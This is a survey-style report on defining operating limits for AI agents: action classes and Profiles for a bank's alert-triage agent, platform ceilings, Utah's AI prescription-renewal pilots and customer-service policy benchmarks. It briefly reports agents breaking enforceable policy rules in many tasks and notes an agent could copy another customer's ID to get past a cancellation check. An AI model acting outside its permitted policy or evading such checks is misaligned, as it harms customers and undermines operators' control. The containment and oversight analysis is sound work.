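Hsu and colleagues sort an agent's possible actions mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
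|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
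| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity report | None, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | None, and adds risk |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, pass on credentials | Amplifies what the agent can do |

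The order depends on more than reversibility. Sending a letter to a customer is harder to undo than blocking a card, but it ranks lower. The last two classes come at the end because they widen what the agent can do next.

Reading has no reversibility rating because the draft leaves data leaks out of scope. But a bank can't undo a leak of customer records, so a Profile records the sensitivity of what the agent can read under "data authority", one of six modifiers it states alongside the tier.

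The draft's axes are not independent, as one of its comparisons shows. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But they rate drafting as fully reversible in their table. The comparison makes sense only if one-click approval is a weak safeguard, so that the assistant is more or less moving funds. Its action class then depends on how carefully somebody reads the draft before clicking, which the autonomy tier should measure.

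The classes are still useful because they correspond to permissions that a bank already manages. An examiner can compare *A*⁺ with the agent's credentials and its log of tool calls, which is about as close as this field gets to measuring the width of a lane. However, the examiner can't classify tools by name, because a tool that runs arbitrary commands could belong to almost any class, depending on which systems its credentials give it access to. Hsu and colleagues also expect that banks with many legacy systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can use, and they recommend close scrutiny of such deployments at any tier.

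When a system has several agents, the list for each one can be accurate without showing what they can do together. For example, one agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, when none of them could do all three alone. The Profile for such a system has to record the combined action and the controls along the chain of agents.

### An agent that triages money-laundering alerts

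An appendix to the draft applies the scheme to an agent that works through alerts about suspicious transactions at a retail bank. In substance, its Profile reads:

- Tier: T2. The agent investigates the alert and recommends a decision, and an analyst approves it
- Domain: retail alerts for structuring (splitting up sums to stay below a reporting threshold) and for rapid movement of funds
- Permitted: read, analyse, draft a narrative, recommend (A1 to A4)
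- Prohibited: regulatory filings, closing cases, freezing accounts, any contact with customers or third parties, and passing on customer data for purposes other than the case
- Envelope: analyst approval before any decision, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence
- Floors: no attempt at a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact; no invented facts in a narrative; detection of the domain's boundary above a set threshold; verified handling of customer data
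- Out of scope: trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions
- Valid for one month, or until a material change to the model, the tools, the patterns covered or the envelope

A floor is a pass-or-fail condition. An agent that fails one gets no Profile, however well it does on average.

It is hard to tell from an alert whether a case is in the agent's domain. The alert can include the name of the rule that triggered it, but not the name of the crime. Somebody evading sanctions might also split up payments, and the bank's software would then flag the case as structuring. The agent would discover that the case was out of scope only after doing much of the work. A robotaxi, by contrast, has a map that shows where the freeway starts. Leaving the domain does little harm here, because the agent has only read and drafted, so it can pass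 the case to an analyst with nothing to undo.

The lists of permitted and prohibited actions both omit moving funds, changing permissions and creating sub-agents. Because the credentials must not allow anything outside *A*⁺, any action the Profile omits is prohibited, which makes the definition restrictive in ISO's sense. This default is safer, but it also excludes class A5, whose first example is writing case notes. The agent has to save its narrative somewhere, so unless saving counts as drafting, the example breaks its own rule.

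Although everything unlisted is already prohibited, the prohibited list is needed to make exceptions within permitted classes. For example, the appendix's other agent, a coding agent, may read but may not access secrets such as passwords, even though accessing a secret is a kind of reading. *A*⁻ therefore contains individual actions as well as whole classes, despite the notation.

### What voids a Profile, and why platforms need a baseline

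Ordinarily, a Profile becomes void when the bank extends the agent to a new ODD, adds a class of action with more serious consequences, removes a critical control or gives another agent new powers to delegate. A change to the model, or to the program around it, does the same if it could alter the behaviour the bank tested. Smaller changes call for a partial retest or none. Hsu and colleagues say more research is needed on which changes belong in which group. They also mention the stricter option of revoking every Profile after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it on fresh information.

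All of this assumes that someone can list the agent's tools. The payments company Stripe runs an internal platform that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and the bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its own platform. On such platforms, the tools differ from session to session. A Profile for the whole platform would have to permit nearly everything, so an examiner would learn nothing useful from it. Separate Profiles for the individual agents would miss faults in the parts they share, such as a credentials template that grants too much access to every agent built from it.

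Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling for every session. No session may exceed a stated tier without passing a gate, actions outside a stated set must be unavailable in software, and no session may reach data outside its authorised context. The platform also keeps an unalterable record of the tools and permissions each session received. Because the profile makes a claim about all sessions, a single counterexample refutes it. The profile covers only containment, so an agent could stay below the ceiling and still do its job badly.

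Each agent's Profile then refers to the baseline. Under the draft's validity rules, a material change to the platform voids the baseline and every Profile that relies on it. But one of the six properties the draft requires of a platform is that it can trace dependencies, so that an update invalidates only the Profiles that directly depend on what changed. These rules are compatible if every agent depends directly on the platform's core but on only a few of its tools. At a bank with thousands of agents, the definition of the core could then determine whether an update voids a few Profiles or all of them.

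### The wider container in vehicle standards

Carmakers have had a similar dispute about what the domain should include. ISO leaves the role of the human driver or dispatcher out of the ODD, but the annex to ISO 34503 on operational design conditions (ODC) includes the vehicle's internal status. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes replacing the ODD with the ODC, because a vehicle's internal status also helps determine whether it can drive safely.

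China adopted the wider notion in a national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, a volunteer project that transcribed the standard into a machine-readable format, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five categories make up the ODD: roads, infrastructure, the objects a car may meet, weather and digital conditions. The other two cover the state of the driver and passengers and the state of the vehicle.

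Manufacturers must mark elements as "allowed" or "not allowed", or state the permitted range, and the driving system must be able to identify every element continuously. An element that is not allowed either prevents the system from starting or makes it exit. A related standard, GB/T 44721-2024 (translated in Code of China's *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, 2024), requires an active system to respond when its ODC are about to stop being met. The ODD is still a distinct part of the ODC, but the system has the same duty to respond to fog as to a problem with the driver.

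For an agent, the same container would hold the agent operating domain, the system configuration and the state of the people supervising it. A reviewer who approves everything by reflex is roughly comparable to a drowsy driver. Such a reviewer is represented in the Profile only indirectly, through the tier.

The rule on continuous identification would be hard to meet for tools. A platform can check at any moment which tools are attached to an agent. But if a tool is a remote service, its owner can change what it does without changing its name or interface, and the platform would not detect the change.

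### Four places to put a tool

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, draw the line differently again. They start from the set *W* of all world states the agent could encounter and certify a subset of it, *W*_ODD. Beside this subset they place an "autonomy envelope":

*E*(*ŵ*) = (*L*, *Π*, *H*)

Here *ŵ* is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, *L* is the level of autonomy, *Π* is the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* is how far the agent may go before its next checkpoint. The certified states determine whether the agent may act at all, and the envelope determines how freely it may act. In the worked example, a care robot has to check on residents in three rooms. A clinical procedure has closed Room 15, so the robot drops that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit, which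 is still inside the domain but lowers the robot's speed limit.

| Scheme | Surroundings | Tools and permitted actions | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Assets, time windows, data sensitivity | Inside the domain | Separate control states |
| Hsu and colleagues | The ODD | An axis of their own | An axis of its own |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Certified world states | In the envelope beside the domain | In the envelope |
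| Chinese ODC, carried over to agents | The ODD, as one part of the ODC | With system state, in the wider container | Separate, as SAE's level is for cars |

The Profile is meant to separate tools from surroundings, but it does so less neatly than its row suggests. Tools appear in five places: the action classes; the identity of the deployment, as a catalogue; a modifier that records whether the tools are fixed or assembled at run time; the control envelope, where one of the controls is to leave out a dangerous tool; and the domain itself, since the draft's glossary includes the "tool surface" in the ODD, although the main text leaves it out.

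As far as permissions go, putting actions inside the domain or beside it makes no difference to what an author can express. Take *W* to be all combinations of asset, time window and data level in SecODD. A SecODD domain is then a set *R* of pairs (*w*, *p*), each consisting of a situation and a response. For each situation, collect the responses it allows:

*Π*(*w*) = {*p* : (*w*, *p*) ∈ *R*}

Let *W*_ODD be the set of all *w* for which *Π*(*w*) is not empty. Together, *W*_ODD and *Π* contain the same information as *R*.

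The Profile's tuple can express less, because one set *A*⁺ applies throughout *O*. Suppose a bank wants an agent to block cards for retail customers but only recommend a block for corporate ones. The bank would have to write two Profiles and add a way to choose between them for each request. The separate lists for the test and production servers have the same problem.

### When a supplier changes a tool

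The schemes differ more in what happens after a change. Suppose the supplier of the bank's case-management software updates it to close a case automatically when the recommendation is "no further action" and the sum is small. The alert-triage agent still makes the same call with the same credentials, but in these cases its recommendation (A4) now has the effect of closing the case (A6), which its Profile prohibits, without an analyst looking at it.

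Under the Profile, the claim has failed both because the agent is causing a prohibited action and because the approval control no longer works. The accountable owner at the bank should withdraw it. But the owner has to find out first, and the draft doesn't require the supplier to tell anyone. A check of the agent's credentials would show nothing wrong. If nobody noticed that cases were closing without an analyst's name on them, the Profile would remain in effect until it expired, up to a month later.

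SecODD assigns responsibility more clearly. The organisation that deploys the agent writes the domain and maintains its versions. The security vendor must validate the operating limits and disclose the known ones, and is responsible for unsafe updates to models, policies and playbooks (scripted responses to an incident). Each model, prompt and plugin carries an identifier so investigators can establish which version influenced an action. This would help the bank, but SecODD's list of actors consists of security, cloud and identity providers, insurers and authorities, and does not include firms that sell ordinary business software.

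Bensalem and colleagues have the most to offer on retesting. They check a plan in three layers: whether it fits the user's intent and the rules (U), whether the world is in a certified state (O), and whether execution stays safe (F). The probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = *p*_U × *p*_O|U × *p*_F|OU

where each later factor assumes that the earlier checks succeeded. For the care robot, they illustrate this with 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. If the bank replaces the model, it has to estimate all the factors again from new runs. They don't discuss a changed tool, but the formula suggests what would follow. If the tool merely executes differently, the first two factors stand and only the last needs a new estimate. If that estimate came out at 0.80, the product would fall to about 0.714.

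Suppose the supplier also rewrites the tool's description. The model reads that description when it plans, so its plans may change, and so may the mix of cases that reaches the later checks. All three factors are then in doubt, so rewording a description could require more retesting than changing a function. The calculation fits a bank poorly, since the third layer was built for collisions and force limits. Nobody has reliable estimates of these factors for software agents, because the usual statistics assume independence and each step in a run depends on the ones before it.

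Under the Chinese rules for the ODC, "recommendations do not close cases" would be a condition on the state of the system. If it stopped being true, the system would have to respond as a car does to bad weather. But an ODC can include only conditions that the system can identify continuously, so the bank would have to build a check for this one before listing it.

### One list or two

The best argument for strict separation comes from procurement. A bank can describe its target operational domain, including its alerts, customers and jurisdictions, before it has chosen a product, and then ask several vendors whether their agents can operate in it. If the domain includes one vendor's tools, no other vendor's agent will fit it.

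Separating the surroundings from the system configuration also keeps the evidence for each separate. A Profile can rest on the bank's own documents (Level 1), its own tests (Level 2) or tests by an independent assessor (Level 3). Each axis has its own level, and the lowest becomes the Profile's headline level. A bank that adds a tool could in principle keep its independent evidence about the domain and repeat only the tests on actions. In practice it would have to repeat more, because Hsu and colleagues derive the tests from all the axes together. The agent's ability to recognise an out-of-scope alert, for example, was tested with the old tools.

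One argument against strictly separating surroundings from system configuration is that an agent can access its surroundings only through tools. A car with a broken camera is still on the road, where other drivers can hit it, but an agent without its case-management tool has no cases. The certified world states of Bensalem and colleagues also include equipment, because they specify which sensors are available. ISO mixes the two as well, with an example in which a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The permitted action depends on the surroundings, so neither a list of surroundings nor a list of configuration settings could express the rule alone.

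Platforms make it even harder to separate surroundings from system configuration. ISO can treat a car's equipment as settled because the manufacturer fixes it before the car goes on the road. When an agent receives a different set of tools in every session, its tools vary about as much as the weather, and somebody has to record them in the same way.

A workable compromise is probably to divide each tool between the two categories. The deployer decides which tools the agent gets and with which credentials, so those choices belong to the system configuration, and the deployer should report any change to them. Somebody else may control what a tool does when the agent calls it, so the tool's behaviour belongs to the surroundings. Permissions would then link the two, as they do in SecODD. Reporting rules won't catch every change a supplier makes, so the deployer has to monitor the tool's behaviour,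 much as a car monitors rain. For example, the bank could send a made-up alert with a recommendation of "no further action" through the case-management software every morning and check that the case is still open.

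## Prescribing agents in Utah: limits by task class

The appendix to the Agent Reliability Profile had to describe its agent's task in words such as "structuring", and it was hard to tell from an alert whether a case fell within that task. Utah has let companies use AI systems for medical prescriptions under agreements that define the task more tightly, including one that names every drug it covers.

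### One assessment for each use

The argument for specifying the task first predates these agreements. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) objected that most AI audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where it will be used. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses, each with its own hazards, that nobody can assess its risk as a whole. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use, because even a hazard that two uses share can have different causes and consequences in each.

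Her version of the ODD has five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | People who use, build or supervise the system, or whose data it processes | End user, data subject, human in the loop |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, interface |
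| Protected characteristics | Traits of people whom the system may treat worse | Age, race, disability, health status |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Data, computing power, money, staff |

These become columns in a hazard table. Assessors go through the combinations and write a row for each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, the application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning severity 2 ("critical") on a four-level scale where 1 is the worst, and frequency B ("probable") on a scale from A to E. The developer then adds a mitigation, rates the hazard again and repeats this until no undesirable risk is left.

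The letter in that rating is a judgement. Khlaaf does not cover how to estimate likelihoods and calls this an open problem for AI systems.

The five categories are better for finding hazards than for setting the limits of a system's domain. If a classifier fails on darker skin, the developer has to repair it, because excluding patients with darker skin would make the stated domain accurate but the service discriminatory. Only the application category does much to limit what a system may do, and "human health" is broad enough to include both acne cream and chemotherapy. But Khlaaf invites users to add finer subcategories, which is roughly what Utah did.

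### 192 drugs

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend the enforcement of certain rules for a company that wants to try out an AI product. Under the Utah Statutes (2024), such an agreement has to specify limits on how the company uses the technology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. In the style of ISO 34503, its main terms would read:

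- Mode: restrictive
- Include: Utah residents whose identity an outside service has verified
- Include: the 192 drugs in an attached list
- Include: renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed
- Exclude: new prescriptions and changes to a treatment plan
- Exclude: controlled substances
- Conditional: after a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician

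The patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The AI confirms that the name matches the patient's, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a network for electronic prescriptions, for a newer prescription. It then asks the patient about their condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If a renewal seems appropriate, it sends the order to the pharmacy.

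A case leaves this path if the AI cannot match the patient or read the prescription, and the patient then sees an apology and an email address for technical support. The AI refers the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, if the answers conflict, if the case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

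Some of these triggers are much easier to check than others. A program can compare two doses, but the agreement gives no figure for the "predetermined safety thresholds" beyond which a case counts as too complex.

Utah's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to their agreement. Renewing an unlisted drug would put the company outside that protection. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

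### A first prescription for acne

On 5 October 2026 the Utah company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI may issue a patient's first prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that no other state had allowed this without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin.

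Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief "solely as outlined in the Proposal" that Nolla submitted. Anything the proposal doesn't mention is therefore outside the domain, and all the parties have to sign any change to it. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm.

Both pilots start with a physician approving everything and then loosen the review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages for Nolla.

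| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a first prescription for acne |
| Permitted drugs | 192 named drugs | A short list of topical treatments |
| Physician approves each prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
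| Length of pilot | 12 months | 12 months |

The list of drugs stays the same from stage to stage, and only the AI's autonomy grows. In the Profile's terms, each system starts at tier T2 and moves to T3 or higher once physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance.

For Doctronic, the number of patients determines when this happens. The agreement names several benchmarks for the first stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. If physicians review one decision for each of 250 patients and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. The same calculation for Nolla's first 100 patients gives an upper limit of 3%.

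Those limits apply to the average over all drugs. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients average 1.3 per drug. Because a few drugs account for a large share of prescriptions, many of the others will probably have had no patients by the end of the first stage. Doctronic could then renew flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, without prior approval and before any physician has checked how the AI handles it. Nolla's patients are spread over far fewer products, so its smaller trial may produce more evidence about each one.

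The final stage would catch rare errors slowly. For example, if two renewals in a month were seriously wrong, a random 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 19% chance. Pharmacists might notice sooner, since Doctronic must mark every renewal as the work of an AI.

### What the first months showed

The renewal pilot was still in its first stage about three months after its January 2026 launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where clinicians disagreed with the AI, the company's analyses put the risk to the patient at "minor-to-moderate" or lower. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users.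 The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

The lack of serious incidents is weak evidence about the AI, because a clinician had to authorise every renewal. The rate at which clinicians agreed with the AI is more informative. *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, reports on it. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. A robotaxi that handed over on more than a quarter of its trips would be a failure, but a prescribing system can do so and still save physicians a lot of work. The 28% also shows that the working domain is much narrower than the list of drugs suggests, since all of these patients wanted a drug the AI is allowed to renew.

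The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, and wanted it shut down. Medical Economics (2026) reports the board's warning that automated refills bypass critical clinical safeguards. A day later, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and the state kept the pilot running. That was a good answer in April, but it won't apply in the later stages, when the safeguards have to work without prior review.

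The state has approved a third pilot, in which Legion Health renews maintenance medications for mental health patients. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. The shortage is a fair reason not to judge the pilots by their errors alone, since a patient who can't get an appointment may go without the drug.

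### Why a list works for prescriptions

Patients can describe their problem to a prescribing AI in any words they like, but the AI's output is an order for a named drug in a stated quantity. A few lines of ordinary software can check that order against the list of permitted drugs before it reaches the pharmacy, without interpreting the conversation. Opioids are not on the list, so the check would catch an order for one however confused or manipulative the conversation was. The state can later run the same check on the pharmacy records. The drug list is therefore about as measurable as a speed limit, which is true of few other limits on an agent's task.

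Medicine's existing product names also help, because nobody had to invent a taxonomy, as Khlaaf did, or persuade pharmacists to use it.

A list can settle cases that a description would leave open. Doctronic's proposal says the pilot focuses on drugs with "low abuse potential", but the second entry on the list is a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Butalbital is a controlled substance under US federal law, although regulators have traditionally exempted this combination. A physician with only the description might well have assumed that the remedy was excluded. The list shows that it is included, so critics have something specific to object to.

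But a drug's name alone isn't always enough to decide whether a renewal is safe. The list includes ketorolac, a painkiller, without a form or a strength. US prescribing rules limit ketorolac tablets to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, while the shortest renewal in the pilot is 30 days. The five-day limit doesn't apply to ketorolac eye drops. The AI's guidelines should stop a 30-day renewal of the tablets, but the list would not. Listing each drug's form, strength and maximum period would close this gap but make the list much longer.

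A list also can't describe the patient. Drug Topics (2026) reported the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI can't. The AI has to ask, and the patient may not know. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered a partial remedy, making the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The office weighed the advantages against how little information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is reasonable, but a record would only give the last blood pressure that somebody measured.

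### Vitamin E and apixaban

Apixaban, which prevents blood clots, is ninth on the list, and vitamin E is last. For both, the AI's task is to renew a prescription, and the steps are the same.

Almost any decision about vitamin E is safe, and a patient who goes without it for a month will rarely notice. Too high a dose of apixaban can cause serious bleeding, and stopping it raises the risk of a stroke. The right dose depends partly on kidney function, which can decline without symptoms, so a patient may answer every question honestly and still mislead the AI. Apixaban would need several rows with high severity ratings in Khlaaf's hazard table, while vitamin E might need one row.

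A safe exit also differs between the two drugs. If the AI can't read a vitamin E label, it can safely apologize and give the patient an email address. A patient with only a few apixaban tablets left needs a physician quickly, so refusing the renewal does not achieve a minimal risk condition. The agreement sends both patients to technical support. Nolla's task is easier in this respect, because a delay in treating acne is unpleasant but rarely dangerous.

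### Occupational task lists as bounds

Most work has no equivalent of a drug list, so people describing what AI does often use a list of occupational tasks. The best known is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which breaks jobs into roughly 19,000 short task statements. Researchers use it to survey how people use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, assigns conversations with the company's Claude models to O*NET tasks and counts them.

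One O*NET task statement for family doctors combines prescribing and administering treatment, medication, vaccination and other specialised care. It would cover both Utah pilots and almost everything else a doctor does to treat a patient. If it defined the AI's operating domain, the AI could prescribe any of the 192 drugs and also the opioids that Utah excluded.

The statements are broad because they were meant to describe jobs. Classification errors also matter less in a survey than in enforcing a boundary. If software assigns 5% of conversations to the wrong task, the totals may still be roughly right because some of the errors cancel out. But an agent that misjudges 5% of requests acts outside its domain each time it wrongly accepts one. A survey of use also shows what people ask AI to do, but not whether AI does it well.

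An AI's measured performance can vary between tasks within a single appointment. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, which may explain much of the gap. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases that didn't match, so a mismatch is not always the AI's mistake. An O*NET label for the whole consultation would hide the difference between diagnosis and treatment. That difference matters for the two pilots because Doctronic's AI works from a diagnosis that a clinician has already made, while Nolla's has to decide whether the patient has acne.

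Utah could account for these differences without changing its lists. Doctronic must already report each month how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and denials. If the company broke those figures down by drug, the state could end prior review for vitamin E after a few dozen patients and keep it for apixaban until physicians had checked several hundred.

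## Customer-service agents: boundaries written in ordinary language

Utah could limit a prescribing AI with a list of drugs because every prescription names one. Airlines and shops state their limits in prose. An airline's policy, for example, covers who may cancel a booking, how many bags each class of member may check, and when customers can get compensation. If an agent takes over customer service, the policy becomes the main part of its operating domain because it determines which requests the agent may grant. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, developed τ-bench, a family of tests that measure how well agents follow such policies.

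### A shop, an airline and a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up two imaginary businesses, an online shop and an airline. The airline's database holds 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives the airline's policy as text and can read and change the database only through tools, such as one that cancels a reservation. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees.

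The tools enforce part of the policy. For instance, a payment fails if the card isn't in the customer's profile. The rest exists only as text. The baggage allowance, for example, depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

In one of the shop's tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To complete the task correctly, the agent must process the return of the bottle, make no other change to the database, and tell her the figures $54.04 and $41.64.

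When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. The wording of the conversation doesn't affect the result, so the check is objective, but it can miss policy violations. An agent that processes the return without asking Mei to confirm it breaks the policy and still passes. The customers' instructions are also clearer than real customers' requests. Each task has a single correct final state only because Yao and colleagues kept rewriting these instructions until they found no ambiguity left, running each shop task more than 40 times.

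Princeton's *Benchmark*, a dashboard of results on the airline tasks, uses only 26 of the original 50 because the others still have faults. Some faults are clerical, such as wrong passenger details, but in other cases the official answer cancels a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. The people who wrote the test had the policy in front of them and plenty of time, and they still misjudged whether it allowed some requests.

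### Four successes in a row

A customer usually has one conversation with the agent, so it isn't enough for the agent to succeed sometimes. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

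Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and for the same agent pass@4 is 100%. It suits programming, where a developer can run tests and keep the attempt that works. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test that requires 20 successes in a row. An agent with a 95% success rate would pass only 36% of the time.

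Comparing pass^k with the average also shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop's tasks, and its pass^8 was roughly 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸). The model must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. An operating domain could exclude the tasks the model often fails, if someone could recognise them in advance.

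One warning sign is a large number of database changes, which a platform can count as they happen. Yao and colleagues found that tasks with more changes were harder. The agent's own confidence is less useful. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each airline task. For most models, the ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

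In 2024, GPT-4o solved 35.2% of the airline tasks. By March 2026, the best agent on Princeton's dashboard solved 83.1%, although on the cleaned set of tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a new version, released that month, which corrects many of the old tasks and adds telephone calls and a banking domain.

The bank is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads its policies over 698 documents, and 51 of its tools appear only in those documents, so the agent has to find a tool before it can use it. The best model solved 25.5% of the tasks at launch, and no model's pass^4 was above 13.4%. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents each task needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, so applying the rules was difficult even without having to find them. Barres, one of the test's developers, reported a best score of 37.4% in May. By December, Qwen3.8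 Max led with 51.3%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

### How much of a policy a program can check

ISO 34503 calls for objective boundaries, and a rule that a program can check provides one. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 tests of agent security and safety for such rules. Of these tests, 61% had no stated policy, and another 24% had only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five tests had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

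The researchers then went through two of those policies sentence by sentence, including one from τ²-Bench, the 2025 version of Sierra's test. They added a third policy, for a medical-records assistant, which they generated with language models. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that no agent could fulfil, then judged whether code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Test | Agent | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
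|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical-records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Without the generated policy, the share rises to 86%. Nearly all the enforceable requirements need only simple checks. For example, the airline agent may not cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, and a program can check the flight records before allowing the cancellation. The original test relied on the agent to follow this rule.

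The remaining requirements fall into four groups:

- Style, such as staying neutral in tone
- Not inventing information
- Following steps in a set order, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's
- Common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it"

The 74% figure is a share of sentences, and some sentences matter more than others. A lapse in tone does an airline little harm, and tone has little to do with the limits of an operating domain. The compensation rule matters more because it controls when the agent may give away money, and it depends on what counts as asking for compensation.

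With the airline policy only in its instructions, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of tasks, and the newer GPT-5 did so in 20%. Adding the checks reduced these violations to zero by construction. The agents also completed more tasks, with GPT-4o rising from 36% to 48% and GPT-5 from 68% to 70%. With 50 tasks, neither gain is statistically significant, but the in-car assistant's rise from 59% to 72% is. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

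The zero is not guaranteed. To make sure that customers cancel only their own tickets, the researchers added a user ID to the cancellation tool and compared it with the ticket's owner. But the agent fills in the ID, and it could copy the owner's ID from the ticket, whoever the customer is. The check would be more reliable if the platform took the ID from the customer's login.

### A request is not like rain

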